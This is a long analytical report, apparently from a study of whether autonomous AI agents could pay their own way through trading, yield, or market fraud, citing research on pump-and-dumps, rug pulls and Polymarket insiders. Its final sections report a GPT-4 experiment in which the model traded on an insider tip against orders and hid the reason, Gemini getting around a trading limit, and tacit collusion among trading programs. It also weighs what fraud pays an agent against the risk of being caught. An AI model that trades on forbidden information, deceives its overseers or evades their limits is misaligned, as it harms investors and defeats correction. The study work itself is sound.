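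In the simulated market, a rule that froze orders after a sharp fall, without consulting a model, reduced the drop after a false headline from almost 10 percent to 1.1 percent. The rule also halted trading needlessly between 0 and 2.4 times in a calm hour, depending on the model. Stop-loss orders made the fall worse when hundreds of agents used them, because each sale pushed the price down to the level at which the next agent would sell. Stopping new trades was safer than selling. Waiting works for an agent that owns its shares outright, but an exchange can still liquidate a leveraged position while the agent waits.

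Wang and Saxena examined 15 published designs for trading agents, seven of which had public code. None of the seven enforced a stop-loss or a position limit outside the model, so developers can't assume that existing software includes these protections.

### Losses without legal recourse

An agent without a legal owner has almost no way to recover stolen money. Blockchain transfers are irreversible, so recovery depends on the thief, the company involved or a court. The agent is neither a person nor a company, so it can't sue or buy insurance in its own name. If it is running without permission, reporting a theft could also lead someone to shut it down.

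Human owners are somewhat better able to recover losses. Bankr promised to refund everyone who lost money from the 14 wallets, and 80 percent of the money from Grok's wallet was returned. But owners often bear the cost of an agent's own mistakes. K99.1FM's *What happens to your money* (2026) describes a trading bot that sent $250,000 instead of a small tip, and says that responsibility falls on users.

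The risk of theft raises the capital an agent needs. If q is the yearly chance of losing everything and s the share of a loss that the victim gets back, then to cover its bills and its average losses an agent needs

capital = yearly bills ÷ (yearly return − q(1 − s))

A trader with yearly bills of $12,000 and a yearly return of 20 percent needs $60,000 in capital to cover the bills if nothing is stolen. Too few thefts are known to estimate the real risk, so this example assumes a 5 percent chance each year of losing everything. An owner who gets back 80 percent of any loss would then need about $63,000, while an agent that gets back nothing would need $80,000. The agent would also have a 40 percent chance of losing everything within ten years and, unlike a person with a salary, no other income to start again with.

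## What an agent could earn from staking, lending and liquidity provision

An agent could also earn yield, the income from leaving its money invested, instead of trading. In crypto, it could stake coins to help run a blockchain, lend them, collect funding payments from leveraged traders, or supply tokens to a decentralised exchange. None of these requires a forecast, and a simple program can handle most of the steps, so the agent could spend almost nothing on model calls.

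### Staking ether

Ethereum's validators lock up ether as a deposit, and the network pays them new ether for checking transactions and publishing blocks. They also collect tips from users and a share of MEV. The average yield was 2.63 percent a year in the third quarter of 2026, down from 2.81 percent in the second, according to figures from the asset manager Bitwise reported in The Block's *Ethereum staking hits record as yields fall and Solana activity grows* (2026). EconoTimes' *Ethereum Validators Hold Record 43.8 Million Ether as Yield Falls* (2026) notes that this is a gross yield. The yield falls as more people stake, because stakers share the rewards. By the end of September, they had locked up 43.8 million ether, nearly 36 percent of the supply.

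More than 96 percent of the yield was new ether, so most of it comes from diluting everyone who holds ether. At the third-quarter rate, the network would create about 1.1 million ether a year for stakers, or 0.9 percent of the supply. A staker's share of all ether would therefore grow by only about 1.7 percent a year, ignoring the fees that Ethereum destroys.

Running a validator takes at least 32 ether, so an agent with $10,000 would have to join a staking service, which keeps part of the reward. Lido, the largest, paid 2.53 percent around April 2026, according to Protos' *Crypto yields are falling below TradFi*. That is $253 a year on $10,000. US government debt paid considerably more in November (Daodu, 2026, *Ethereum Staking Pays About 3% and a 10-Year Treasury Pays 4.8%*).

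Ether's price affects a staker's return far more than the yield does. EconoTimes' *Staked Ether (ETH) Reaches 36.32% of Supply in Latest Ethereum Reading* (2026) reports a price of $2,069.95 on 10 November 2026, and Basis Desk's *Crypto Basis Yields Compress as RWA Perps Pass $11B* (2026) gives $1,801 nine days later. Over those nine days, an agent with $10,000 of staked ether would have lost about $1,300, or 13 percent, and earned about $6 in rewards. Earning 13 percent from staking at 2.63 percent a year would take nearly five years.

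A longer fall in ether's price also reduces the agent's income, because the rewards are paid in ether. The Block's *Ethereum, Solana and Avalanche get busier and cheaper* reports that all three networks' coins lost roughly half their value or more in a year. An agent whose staking rewards just covered a $12,000 bill at the start of such a year would be earning less than $6,000 by the end. Even BlackRock, which sells a staked-ether fund, advises investors to consider staking only after deciding to hold ether (Jacobs and Mitchnick, 2026, *Ethereum staking explained*).

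### Lending stablecoins

An agent can avoid most of this price risk by lending stablecoins, tokens designed to stay worth one dollar. On Aave, the largest lending protocol, depositors put coins in a shared pool. Borrowers must post collateral worth more than their loan, and the interest they pay goes mostly to the depositors:

deposit rate = borrowing rate × share of the pool on loan × (1 − protocol's cut)

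If borrowers pay 5 percent interest, the protocol keeps a tenth of it and 80 percent of the pool is on loan, depositors earn 3.6 percent.

Around April 2026, the lending protocol Aave paid 2.61 percent on the stablecoin USDC and 1.84 percent on USDT, according to Protos. Tokens backed by US government debt paid about 3.4 percent on average, so Aave depositors were taking the risk of a software failure for a lower return than government debt paid. Another protocol, Sky, paid 3.75 percent, but about 70 percent of its income came from outside the blockchain, including from government debt.

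Aave's developer advertised a higher rate when it opened its savings app to the public on 25 November. The Block's *Aave Labs publicly launches savings app as balances top $63 million* (2026) gives a variable base rate of 6 percent for 90 days on balances of up to $100,000. An agent with $10,000 would earn about $148 over the 90 days if the rate held, though the 90-day term looks like an introductory offer. The app is also open only to verified users, so an agent without a legal owner probably couldn't use it.

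### Collecting funding payments

When the funding rate on perpetual futures is positive, an agent can collect payments from the buyers without betting on the price. With $10,000, it might buy $8,000 of bitcoin, short $8,000 of bitcoin perpetual futures, and keep the remaining $2,000 as collateral for the short. If bitcoin falls, the gain on the short cancels the loss on the coins, and the reverse happens if bitcoin rises.

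Basis Desk puts bitcoin's funding rate at 3 to 5 percent a year in 2026, but this figure is rough because the site publishes AI-generated news. At 4 percent, the agent would earn $320 a year, or 3.2 percent of its $10,000. Opening and closing both positions at 5.5 basis points per order would cost about $18, which would take 20 days to earn back.

The positions cancel out only while both stay open. If bitcoin rises 25 percent, the short loses $2,000, which is all the money behind it, so the exchange would liquidate it before the price got that far. The agent's coins would have gained just as much, but to prevent that liquidation the agent would have to sell some and move the money to the exchange in time. A program can watch for this at all hours, but it can't move money out of an exchange that has stopped withdrawals. After thieves took $6.34 billion from Binance on 29 October 2026, the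 exchange didn't reopen withdrawals until 1 November, according to The Block's *Binance* (2026). Binance covered the theft with its own money.

Funding payments can also change direction. Protos' *There’s a 500% penalty on Hyperliquid oil short-selling* describes a day in September 2026 when traders betting against oil had to pay the other side at an annual rate of 500 percent. On an $8,000 position, that is about $110 a day, so three such days would cost more than the bitcoin trade earns in a year.

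This trade used to pay much better. The company Ethena sells a ready-made version through its synthetic dollar, USDe. The yield-bearing form of USDe paid more than 50 percent at its peak in 2024 and 3.56 percent around April 2026. The crypto exchange Bybit (2026) offered up to 5.25 percent on USDe in November, but by then funding-rate trades in crypto made up only 17 percent of the assets backing USDe. Basis Desk reports that traders have moved to perpetual futures on shares, where funding averaged 11 percent. Only 2 percent of USDe's backing was in trades on shares and other real-world assets, which suggests that even a specialist found that rate hard to earn safely or on large sums.

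### What a liquidity provider loses when prices move

People who supply tokens to a pool on a decentralised exchange receive the fees traders pay. In return, they let the pool's formula trade their tokens. Under the constant-product rule, a pool always holds equal values of its two tokens, so it sells whichever is rising and buys whichever is falling.

Suppose an agent supplies $5,000 and 5,000 tokens to a pool when the token costs $1. If the price changes to r dollars, arbitrage bots trade with the pool until the agent's share consists of 5,000√r dollars and 5,000/√r tokens, worth 10,000√r in all. If the agent had kept its dollars and tokens, they would be worth 5,000(1 + r). Before fees, the difference as a share of what it would have had is

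2√r/(1 + r) − 1

| Token price | Value if held | Value in the pool | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $7,500 | $7,071 | −5.7% |
| $1.25 | $11,250 | $11,180 | −0.6% |
| $2 | $15,000 | $14,142 | −5.7% |
| $4 | $25,000 | $20,000 | −20% |

This is called impermanent loss because it disappears if the price returns to where it started. The agent in the last row still doubled its money, but it would have made $5,000 more by holding its tokens outside the pool.

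Another measure counts losses that remain even when the price returns to its starting point. *Automated Market Making and Loss-Versus-Rebalancing* (Milionis et al., 2022) compares the pool with a portfolio that makes the same trades at the current market price. In the earlier arbitrage example, a $2 million pool lost $99 to a searcher when the token rose from $1 to $1.02. The liquidity providers would have kept that $99 if they had sold at the market price. If the token then falls back to $1, another searcher makes about the same amount. The impermanent loss is now zero, but the providers have nearly $200 less than if they had made both trades at market prices.

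A small price change of z costs them about z²/8 of the pool's value. For the 2 percent rise, that is 0.0004/8 × $2 million, or $100. Over a year, the squared price changes add up to the variance σ², so

yearly loss versus rebalancing = σ²/8

For a token with 80 percent volatility, this loss comes to 0.64/8, or 8 percent a year. The $2 million pool would need $160,000 a year in fees to offset it. At a 0.3 percent fee, that takes about $146,000 of trading a day. At 40 percent volatility, the loss is 2 percent a year.

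*Partially Active Automated Market Makers* (2026) gives a general formula for the yearly loss, σ²θ(1 − θ)/2, in pools that keep a share θ of their value in one token. At 80 percent volatility, a pool with an 80/20 split would lose 5.1 percent a year, less than an evenly split pool. But if the larger share is in the volatile token, the provider is more exposed to its price. These formulas assume that arbitrageurs correct the price continuously and pay no fee. Real pools charge a fee, which makes the smallest corrections unprofitable and reduces the loss somewhat.

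### What liquidity providers have earned

Uniswap, the leading decentralised exchange on Ethereum, introduced a third version in 2021 that lets providers choose the price range in which the pool uses their money. With a range of 80 to 120 around a price of 100, a provider needs about a tenth of the money to offer traders the same liquidity. Both fees and losses are therefore about ten times as large for each dollar supplied. At 80 percent volatility, the loss versus rebalancing would be about 80 percent a year while the price stayed in the range. If the price leaves the range, the provider stops earning fees and holds only the token that has done worse.

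*Impermanent Loss in Uniswap v3* (Loesch, Hindman and colleagues, 2021) examined 17 pools that held 43 percent of the money in Uniswap v3, from May to September 2021. Providers earned $199.3 million in fees but had $260.1 million in impermanent loss, so as a group they would have been $60.8 million better off holding their tokens. Of these providers, 49.5 percent did worse than if they had held. In one large pool of ether and USDC, 62 percent of wallets lost an average of $18,245 each, while the other 38 percent gained an average of $2,251.

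An AI agent might not have gained from watching its positions constantly, since Loesch and colleagues found no significant difference in results between providers who adjusted their positions and those who left them alone. Positions open for more than a month lost about $1.10 for every dollar they earned in fees, and those open for between an hour and a day lost about $1.80. The only providers who consistently made money supplied liquidity for a single block to collect the fee on a trade they expected. An agent that did this would compete with MEV bots. Three of the four researchers worked for Bancor, a rival exchange that offered insurance against impermanent loss, so they had an interest in finding large losses.

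A later study, *Measuring Arbitrage Losses and Profitability of AMM Liquidity* (Fritsch and Canidio, 2024), found better results in some pools. It used trading records from 2022 and 2023 to calculate what a small position would have earned in fees and lost to arbitrageurs. In most of the largest Uniswap v3 pools, fees did not cover the losses. In the busiest ether-USDC pool, they covered about 80 percent. In several pools of less popular tokens, fees matched the losses or exceeded them by up to 50 percent.

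Surprisingly, fees in Uniswap's second version, which has no price ranges, were about three times the losses during 2023. Fritsch and Canidio suggest that in the newer version, providers who keep moving their money to the best range take fees away from those who don't. At 50 percent volatility, the formula gives a loss of 3.1 percent a year, so fees of three times that would leave about 6 percent, or $600 on $10,000. That is probably an upper estimate, because the study's losses allow for the pool fee and should be lower than the formula's.

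The calculation leaves out changes in the price of ether. An agent could accept that risk on the half of its money that is in ether, or pay to hedge it. The high fees may also have attracted more providers since 2023, which would reduce each one's share.

### What can destroy the principal

A yield of 3 percent is no use to an agent that loses the money earning it. The main dangers have all occurred at least once:

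| Danger | Case | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in a protocol's code | Euler, March 2023 | An attacker took about $197 million from the lending protocol, then returned most of it |
| Stablecoin loses its peg | TerraUSD, May 2022 | The token lost nearly all its value within days |
| Penalty on validators | Staked, February 2021 | 75 validators lost about 18 ether in total |
| Bad debt in lending pools | Aave and Compound, April 2026 | Thieves borrowed against worthless collateral, leaving about $246 million unpaid |

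A validator that signs conflicting messages incurs a penalty called slashing. The 75 validators had deposited 2,400 ether, so they lost less than 1 percent. The penalty is much larger when many validators break the rules at the same time. Holloran's *Ethereum Staking Explained* also warns that a staker who wants to leave has to wait in a queue and can't sell the ether in the meantime.

Stablecoins can also lose their peg. USDC fell to about 87 cents in March 2023 after a bank that held part of its reserves failed, and recovered within days. An agent that had to sell at the low to pay a bill would have lost as much as it would earn in more than four years at 3 percent interest.

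The bad debt of April 2026 shows how a failure in one protocol can harm depositors in another. KelpDAO issues rsETH, a token that represents staked ether. According to Crypto Valley Journal's *KelpDAO chain reaction* (2026), attackers broke into the system that verified transfers of rsETH between blockchains and obtained 116,500 unbacked tokens. They used most of these as collateral on Aave, whose own software worked as designed, and borrowed about $195 million in ether.

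Depositors rushed to withdraw, and within two days borrowers held all the money in Aave's stablecoin pools, according to Protos' *Aave TVL still down 43% since KelpDAO hack*. The remaining depositors couldn't withdraw until someone repaid a loan or made a new deposit. A coalition of crypto companies replaced the missing collateral, and Aave declared all its markets normal by late May. Most depositors who waited probably lost nothing, but a self-funding agent with a hosting bill due might not have been able to wait.

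These risks have a large effect when the yield is small. If an agent earns 3 percent a year and has a 1 percent chance each year of losing everything, its expected return is about 2 percent. Spreading the money over several protocols makes a total loss less likely but doesn't improve the expected return.

### How much money an agent would need

An agent with a bill of $1,000 a month needs capital equal to $12,000 divided by its yearly rate of return. The figures in the table exclude losses of principal and hold only if each rate lasts.

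| Source | Yearly rate | Date | Capital needed | What $10,000 earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USDC lent on Aave | 2.61% | About April 2026 | $460,000 | $261 |
| Staked ether, before fees | 2.63% | July–September 2026 | $456,000 | $263 |
| Round figure for comparison | 3% | | $400,000 | $300 |
| Bitcoin funding, 80% invested | 3.2% | 2026 | $375,000 | $320 |
| Tokens backed by US government debt | 3.38% | About April 2026 | $355,000 | $338 |
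| Ten-year US government debt | 4.8% | November 2026 | $250,000 | $480 |
| USDe on Bybit, highest rate | 5.25% | November 2026 | $229,000 | $525 |

An agent with a bill of $12,000 a year would need $400,000 earning 3 percent to cover it. A 1 percent yearly chance of losing everything would lower the expected return to about 2 percent and raise the amount needed to about $600,000. An agent with $10,000 earning 3 percent would make $300 a year, enough to pay about nine days of the same bill.

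Passive yield is much more useful to an agent that spends very little. Calling qwen3.7-plus every four hours costs $43 a year, and a small server might cost another $120. At 3 percent, the yield on about $5,400 would cover both for as long as the rate lasted and nothing went wrong. The agent could stay online for years, but it couldn't afford to do much.

Yield is also a benchmark for a trading agent. An agent that has $10,000 and spends $695 a year on model calls must make $995 a year from trading, or about 10 percent, to match a program that lends the money at 3 percent and never calls a model. The agent can narrow the gap by lending whatever cash it isn't using.

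A human owner has little reason to accept these risks for 3 percent, since government debt pays more. The yields matter most to an agent that has no legal identity, can't open a brokerage account, and already has either several hundred thousand dollars or almost no expenses.

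## Whether manipulation and fraud pay better than honest trading

Lending out $10,000 earns an agent about $300 a year, and most language models in live trials lost money trading. Some dishonest traders have made far more than $300 in a few minutes. Their profits come from the people on the other side of the trade, many of them small investors, and taking this money is usually a crime. How realistic such an income is still matters for judging whether an agent could support itself.

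### Manipulation, insider trading, fraud and theft

Market manipulation means trading, or spreading false information, to push a price away from where honest trading would put it. In a pump-and-dump, the organisers buy an asset, persuade others to buy it so that the price rises, and sell before it falls. Insider trading means trading on important information that the public doesn't have, in breach of a duty to an employer or to whoever supplied the information.

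Token fraud means selling a crypto token by deceiving buyers about what it is or what its creators intend. In a rug pull, for example, the creators attract buyers and then sell their own tokens or withdraw the money that backs trading, and the price collapses.

Large hacks are no evidence of what a trader could earn, because a hacker steals through a software flaw and doesn't need a buyer or a price forecast. In *From Hype to Collapse*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish hacks, which exploit an error in the code, from rug pulls, which usually take place in code that works as designed.

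### Pump-and-dump groups

Organisers of crypto pumps often announce what they are doing. Dhawan and Putniņš (2020), in *A new wolf in town?*, studied 355 pumps on two exchanges between December 2017 and June 2018. In each, a group's administrators named a coin and called on their followers to buy it. The price rose by 65 percent on average and took about eight minutes to peak.

Dhawan and Putniņš estimate that the organisers bought $24.4 million of coins before the pumps and made $6.0 million in profit, or about 25 percent. That comes to $17,000 per pump on purchases of $69,000. The estimate is rough because the exchange data don't identify the traders and the calculation assumes that the organisers sold at the average price between the announcement and the peak. Li, Shin and Wang (2025) also found in *Cryptocurrency Pump and Dump* that prices rose before pumps began, which suggests that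 insiders were gaining at outsiders' expense.

A pump only moves money between its participants, so when the organisers profit, the others must lose as a group. Dhawan and Putniņš found that more people joined when recent pumps had done well and when crypto gambling was more popular. They conclude that the followers are mostly overconfident traders and people who want to gamble. The organisers therefore have a reliable supply of people who will trade at a bad price, which most honest traders lack.

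Cernera, La Morgia and colleagues (2026), in *Pump-and-Dump meets Honeypot Tokens*, examined 3,677 operations that 83 Telegram channels advertised as pumps between May 2021 and January 2025. In 71.5 percent of them, ordinary buyers could not resell the token, or could do so only at a near-total loss. The averages below combine gains and losses.

| Group | Share that gained | Average result per operation |
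|---|---|---|
| Creators of tokens that trapped buyers | 99.3% | +$2,702 |
| Buyers of those tokens | 13.7% | −$94 |
| Early buyers in ordinary pumps | 60.4% | +$202 |
| Late buyers in ordinary pumps | 13.4% | −$73 |

The early buyers bought within the week before a pump and sold during it. They include organisers and ordinary investors, whom Cernera and colleagues could not tell apart. Even among these early buyers, four in ten lost money. An agent that only followed the channels would probably have been among the late buyers or, worse, the trapped ones.

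Five operations at the creators' average profit would cover a yearly bill of $12,000. One organiser appears to have run 27 linked operations in 45 days and made $80,069. These figures are reliable because the blockchain records every payment, but they exclude whatever the organisers spent on gathering an audience.

### Fraudulent token launches

Chen and colleagues looked at 100,063 tokens that began trading on three exchanges on the Solana blockchain in the first half of 2025. They classified 76,469 as rug pulls, and a manual check of 382 of them suggested that very few of these labels were wrong. At least $151 million went to 7,322 addresses, an average of about $20,600 each.

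Most of the people behind these tokens earned much less than the average. Among addresses that took their profit in Solana's coin, SOL, the mean profit was 60 SOL and the median was 6. Chen and colleagues also identified 78 large groups, with a median of 36 addresses and 48.5 tokens. The most successful group made $989,000, but the median group made $5,052. If the median group did equally well in the second half of the year, it would make about $10,100 from about a hundred tokens, which would not cover a $12,000 bill.

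*Serial Rug-Pull-Like Exits on Pump.fun* (Gafarov, 2026) examined groups of wallets that repeatedly launched tokens on Pump.fun, a website for creating tokens on Solana. The data cover nine periods of one to three days between April 2024 and December 2025. Among 1,657 groups with at least ten tokens that had attracted a certain amount of money, 90 percent received more from sales than they spent on purchases. The median surplus was 10.4 SOL, or $1,560 at $150 per SOL.

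Gafarov warns that this surplus is not proven profit. The records leave out some costs and transfers, and the sample excludes the worst failures because it includes only tokens that had attracted money. Among groups Gafarov selected for repeated collapses, the total changed from positive to negative in some periods under different definitions of a group, or after deducting trading costs of about 2 percent each way. The pattern also does not prove fraud, since creators may sell early for other reasons.

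The profits were also uneven, with the best tenth of the tokens producing 62 percent of all positive results. In Gafarov's simulations, the outcome depended mainly on how much attention a token attracted, on fees and on the group's own trading.

Launching a token costs less than $20, so many tokens compete for attention. Gafarov's data include 424,216 launches across nine periods, about a thousand an hour. *Predicting the success of new crypto-tokens* (2026) reports that some creators issued more than 2,000 tokens in a single month. An agent that can launch tokens automatically would have little advantage, since other people's programs already do so.

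### Suspected insiders on Polymarket

Insiders have made much larger sums from fewer trades. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) covers every Polymarket question settled between January 2021 and mid-March 2026. The group looked for long shots, which it defines as purchases by one wallet totaling at least $2,500 within an hour, at an average price of 35 cents or less. Overall, 14 percent of these bets won, but 52 percent of those on military questions did. If all the military bets had cost 35 cents, the highest price included, they would have made an average profit of 48 percent.

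Eight wallets made $1.8 million by betting that the United States would strike Iran in June 2025. Their winning bets were on whether a strike would happen by Saturday, Sunday or Monday, and one attack settled all three questions. Many of the military bets must be linked in this way, so the 52 percent win rate is based on far fewer events than the number of bets suggests.

The group acknowledges that a high win rate doesn't prove insider trading, because the market may have misjudged the odds. It also compared the share of wallets that won at least 90 percent of their long shots on two kinds of question. The share was 18 percent on questions decided by institutions such as armies and central banks, and 11 percent on questions decided by the public, mainly elections. Insiders are unlikely to know how an election will end. If 11 percent is what luck and ordinary skill produce, they would explain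 about three in five of the near-perfect records on institutional questions.

A second analysis in August extended the data to 5 May 2026. Landymore (2026), in *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets*, reports that the analysis found 152 suspicious wallets that had bet on military questions. They won 97.2 percent of the time on average and made $8 million in total, or about $53,000 per wallet, enough to pay a $12,000 annual bill for more than four years. The win rate is partly a product of selection, because the group chose these wallets because their betting looked like that of insiders, and Task & Purpose describes the near-perfect results as those of the most successful accounts.

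Two criminal cases give a clearer idea of what private information can be worth, although the figures are prosecutors' allegations. CryptoPotato's *US Soldier Charged With Using Classified Intel to Win $400K on Polymarket* reports that an American soldier bet about $33,000 on events in Venezuela and made $410,000. He says he is innocent, according to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Profiting from War*, and his trial was due in December. CoinGeek's *Google worker faces charges over $1.2M in Polymarket trades* describes an engineer who allegedly bet $2.75 million on questions about his employer's data and made $1.2 million.

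These returns far exceed what an honest trader could expect, but an insider can't earn them regularly. The soldier allegedly knew about one operation. Task & Purpose quotes the researchers as saying that such an edge is "valuable only within a limited set of markets".

### What the recorded cases leave out

Known cases may understate what dishonest trading pays, because careful people avoid detection. Dhawan and Putniņš cite an estimate that only 0.3 percent of stock-market manipulation is prosecuted. The count of long shots on Polymarket would leave out an insider who never bet as much as $2,500 within an hour, and Chen and colleagues counted only money they could trace directly.

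But failures are also easy to miss. Chen and colleagues left out tokens that never progressed beyond Pump.fun, where nearly all launches become worthless. Cernera and colleagues could include only tokens that a channel had promoted, and they searched for those channels in late 2024 and early 2025, when some unsuccessful ones had probably disappeared. Newspapers covered the insider who won $400,000, but they tend not to cover insiders whose information was wrong. The missing failures matter more for a new agent than for an established group, because a newcomer without followers or contacts is more likely to fail.

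### What an AI agent would have and what it would lack

A self-funding agent has no employer, so it usually has no private information to misuse. An agent that works inside a company may see confidential files, as the Google engineer allegedly did. If it traded on them, it would breach the same duties that a human employee would, and its owner would probably be held responsible.

An AI agent could instead copy suspected insiders, because every bet on Polymarket appears on a public blockchain. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective says that some AI bots already look for such bets. In one case, two traders copied a suspected insider's bet on an attack on Iran, staking $200,000 and $100,000. Following public records isn't generally insider trading, but it is profitable only if the price hasn't already risen to match the true odds. Copiers also follow people who are merely guessing, and none of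 this research shows what copiers earn on average.

Manipulation and token fraud depend most on having an audience. In Cernera and colleagues' data, each operation trapped about 29 buyers, but organisers found them through channels they had built up over time. One group that Dhawan and Putniņš describe had about 63,000 members. A language model can write posts all day, and the popularity of aixbt's market commentary shows that an AI agent can attract readers, but it would still have to compete with thousands of other promoters for the same people.

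The main economic difference between fraud and honest trading is that lack of capital is a smaller obstacle to fraud. An honest trader's profit is limited by the size of their own account, while the profit from a fraud depends mostly on how much money the victims bring. The organiser of the 27 linked operations put about $13,800 into the first one, not much more than the $10,000 each model received in Alpha Arena.

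Victims are also becoming easier to protect. Cernera and colleagues released a free program that simulates buying and selling a token to check whether a buyer could resell it. It flagged 90 percent of 1,859 tokens that other researchers had labelled as traps, and none of 967 legitimate ones. If wallets and exchanges ran this check before each purchase, this kind of fraud would earn much less.

### Whether AI traders would break the rules

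AI traders may reach some of the same results as a price-fixing ring without anyone planning it. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), the economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market with several well-informed traders. Each was a program that used reinforcement learning to find out, by trial and error, which orders were profitable. The programs could not communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate, but they learned to trade less aggressively on their information. As a result, prices reflected less of that information, and all the programs earned more than they would have by competing.

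They did this in two ways. In some markets, when the price suggested that someone had traded too much, the programs traded aggressively for a while, which made trading too much unprofitable. In others, the programs learned from a few unlucky results to avoid aggressive orders that would have been profitable on average. They all benefited because they all made this mistake.

The simulations are good evidence that collusion can arise without an agreement, but much weaker evidence that it happens in real markets. Collusion also requires traders large enough to influence the price, and an agent with $10,000 could do that only in very small markets. Language models don't learn to trade through long trial and error the way the simulated programs did. DXRG's agents did the opposite of colluding when they crowded into the same purchases.

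A language model may also break a rule it has been given. In 2023 the safety organisation Apollo Research had OpenAI's GPT-4 manage a simulated portfolio for a company that was pressing it for better results. The model received a tip about a coming merger and had been told that the company did not allow insider trading. It often traded on the tip anyway, then usually hid the real reason from its manager.

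That experiment shows that a model can do this, but not how often a current one would, because companies have since released many newer models and trained them differently. Repeating the test would not settle the question either, because a model may recognise a famous scenario, as Gemini 3.5 Flash apparently did with an old news hoax. More recently, Gemini 2.5 Flash found a way around one of Nof1's trading limits, but this was a single episode involving a harmless rule, so it is weak evidence about serious crimes.

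An agent built to commit fraud would need a model that complied every time. An agent that only has to pay its bills might start trading dishonestly if honest trading kept failing, much as pressure for better results seems to have influenced GPT-4. How likely this is with current models is uncertain.

### What it costs to get caught

Blockchain records last indefinitely, so investigators can connect a fraud to earlier ones years later. By tracing the money, Cernera and colleagues linked 1,661 operations, about 63 percent of all those that trapped buyers, into 70 clusters. But the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security* says that wallets pooling many users' money frustrated its attempts to identify the suspected insiders. Investigators with legal powers can demand records that a nonprofit like the Collective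 can't.

Enforcement on prediction markets has increased. *Polymarket flags dozens of military insider trading cases to DOJ* (Washington Examiner) reports that Polymarket had referred the accounts to the Justice Department before the August analysis appeared. *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients* (Tupikova, 2026) describes another case. *SEC eyes enforcement action over prediction market insider trading* (Stephanie, 2026) reports that the US securities regulator is watching these markets for insider trading and fraud.

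The Google engineer faces up to 50 years in prison if convicted on all counts. Nobody can imprison an AI agent, but its owner or developer may be liable. Even an agent without an owner depends on companies that can stop it without a trial. An exchange can block its account, a hosting company can shut down its server, and the issuers of the stablecoins USDT and USDC can freeze those tokens in its wallet.

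Suppose each scheme earns g, and p is the chance that it costs the agent everything it owns, L. Another scheme then has a positive expected return only if

p < g / (g + L)

The more an agent owns, the lower the risk per scheme at which it would break even. If g is $2,700, the average profit of the token creators, that risk is 21 percent for an agent that owns $10,000 and 2.2 percent for one that owns $120,000.

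The risk also adds up, because an agent with a $12,000 yearly bill would need about five such schemes a year, or 50 in ten years.

| Chance of losing everything, per scheme | Chance of lasting one year | Chance of lasting ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 99% | 86% |
| 1% | 95% | 61% |
| 5% | 77% | 8% |

Nobody knows the true risk. The lowest figure matches the estimated share of stock-market manipulation that leads to prosecution, but an agent could lose its money or its server without anyone being prosecuted. The calculation also assumes that every scheme attracts as many victims as the average one in Cernera and colleagues' data, but a newcomer may attract fewer.

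There is good evidence that dishonest trading has paid some organisers and insiders better than honest trading would have. The evidence that an AI agent could do the same is much weaker, because an agent would start without followers or private information. An agent that spends very little has the least to gain from fraud, because income from lending may already cover its bills. An agent with large bills would have to keep committing fraud for as long as it ran, each time harming more people and giving investigators another transaction to trace.
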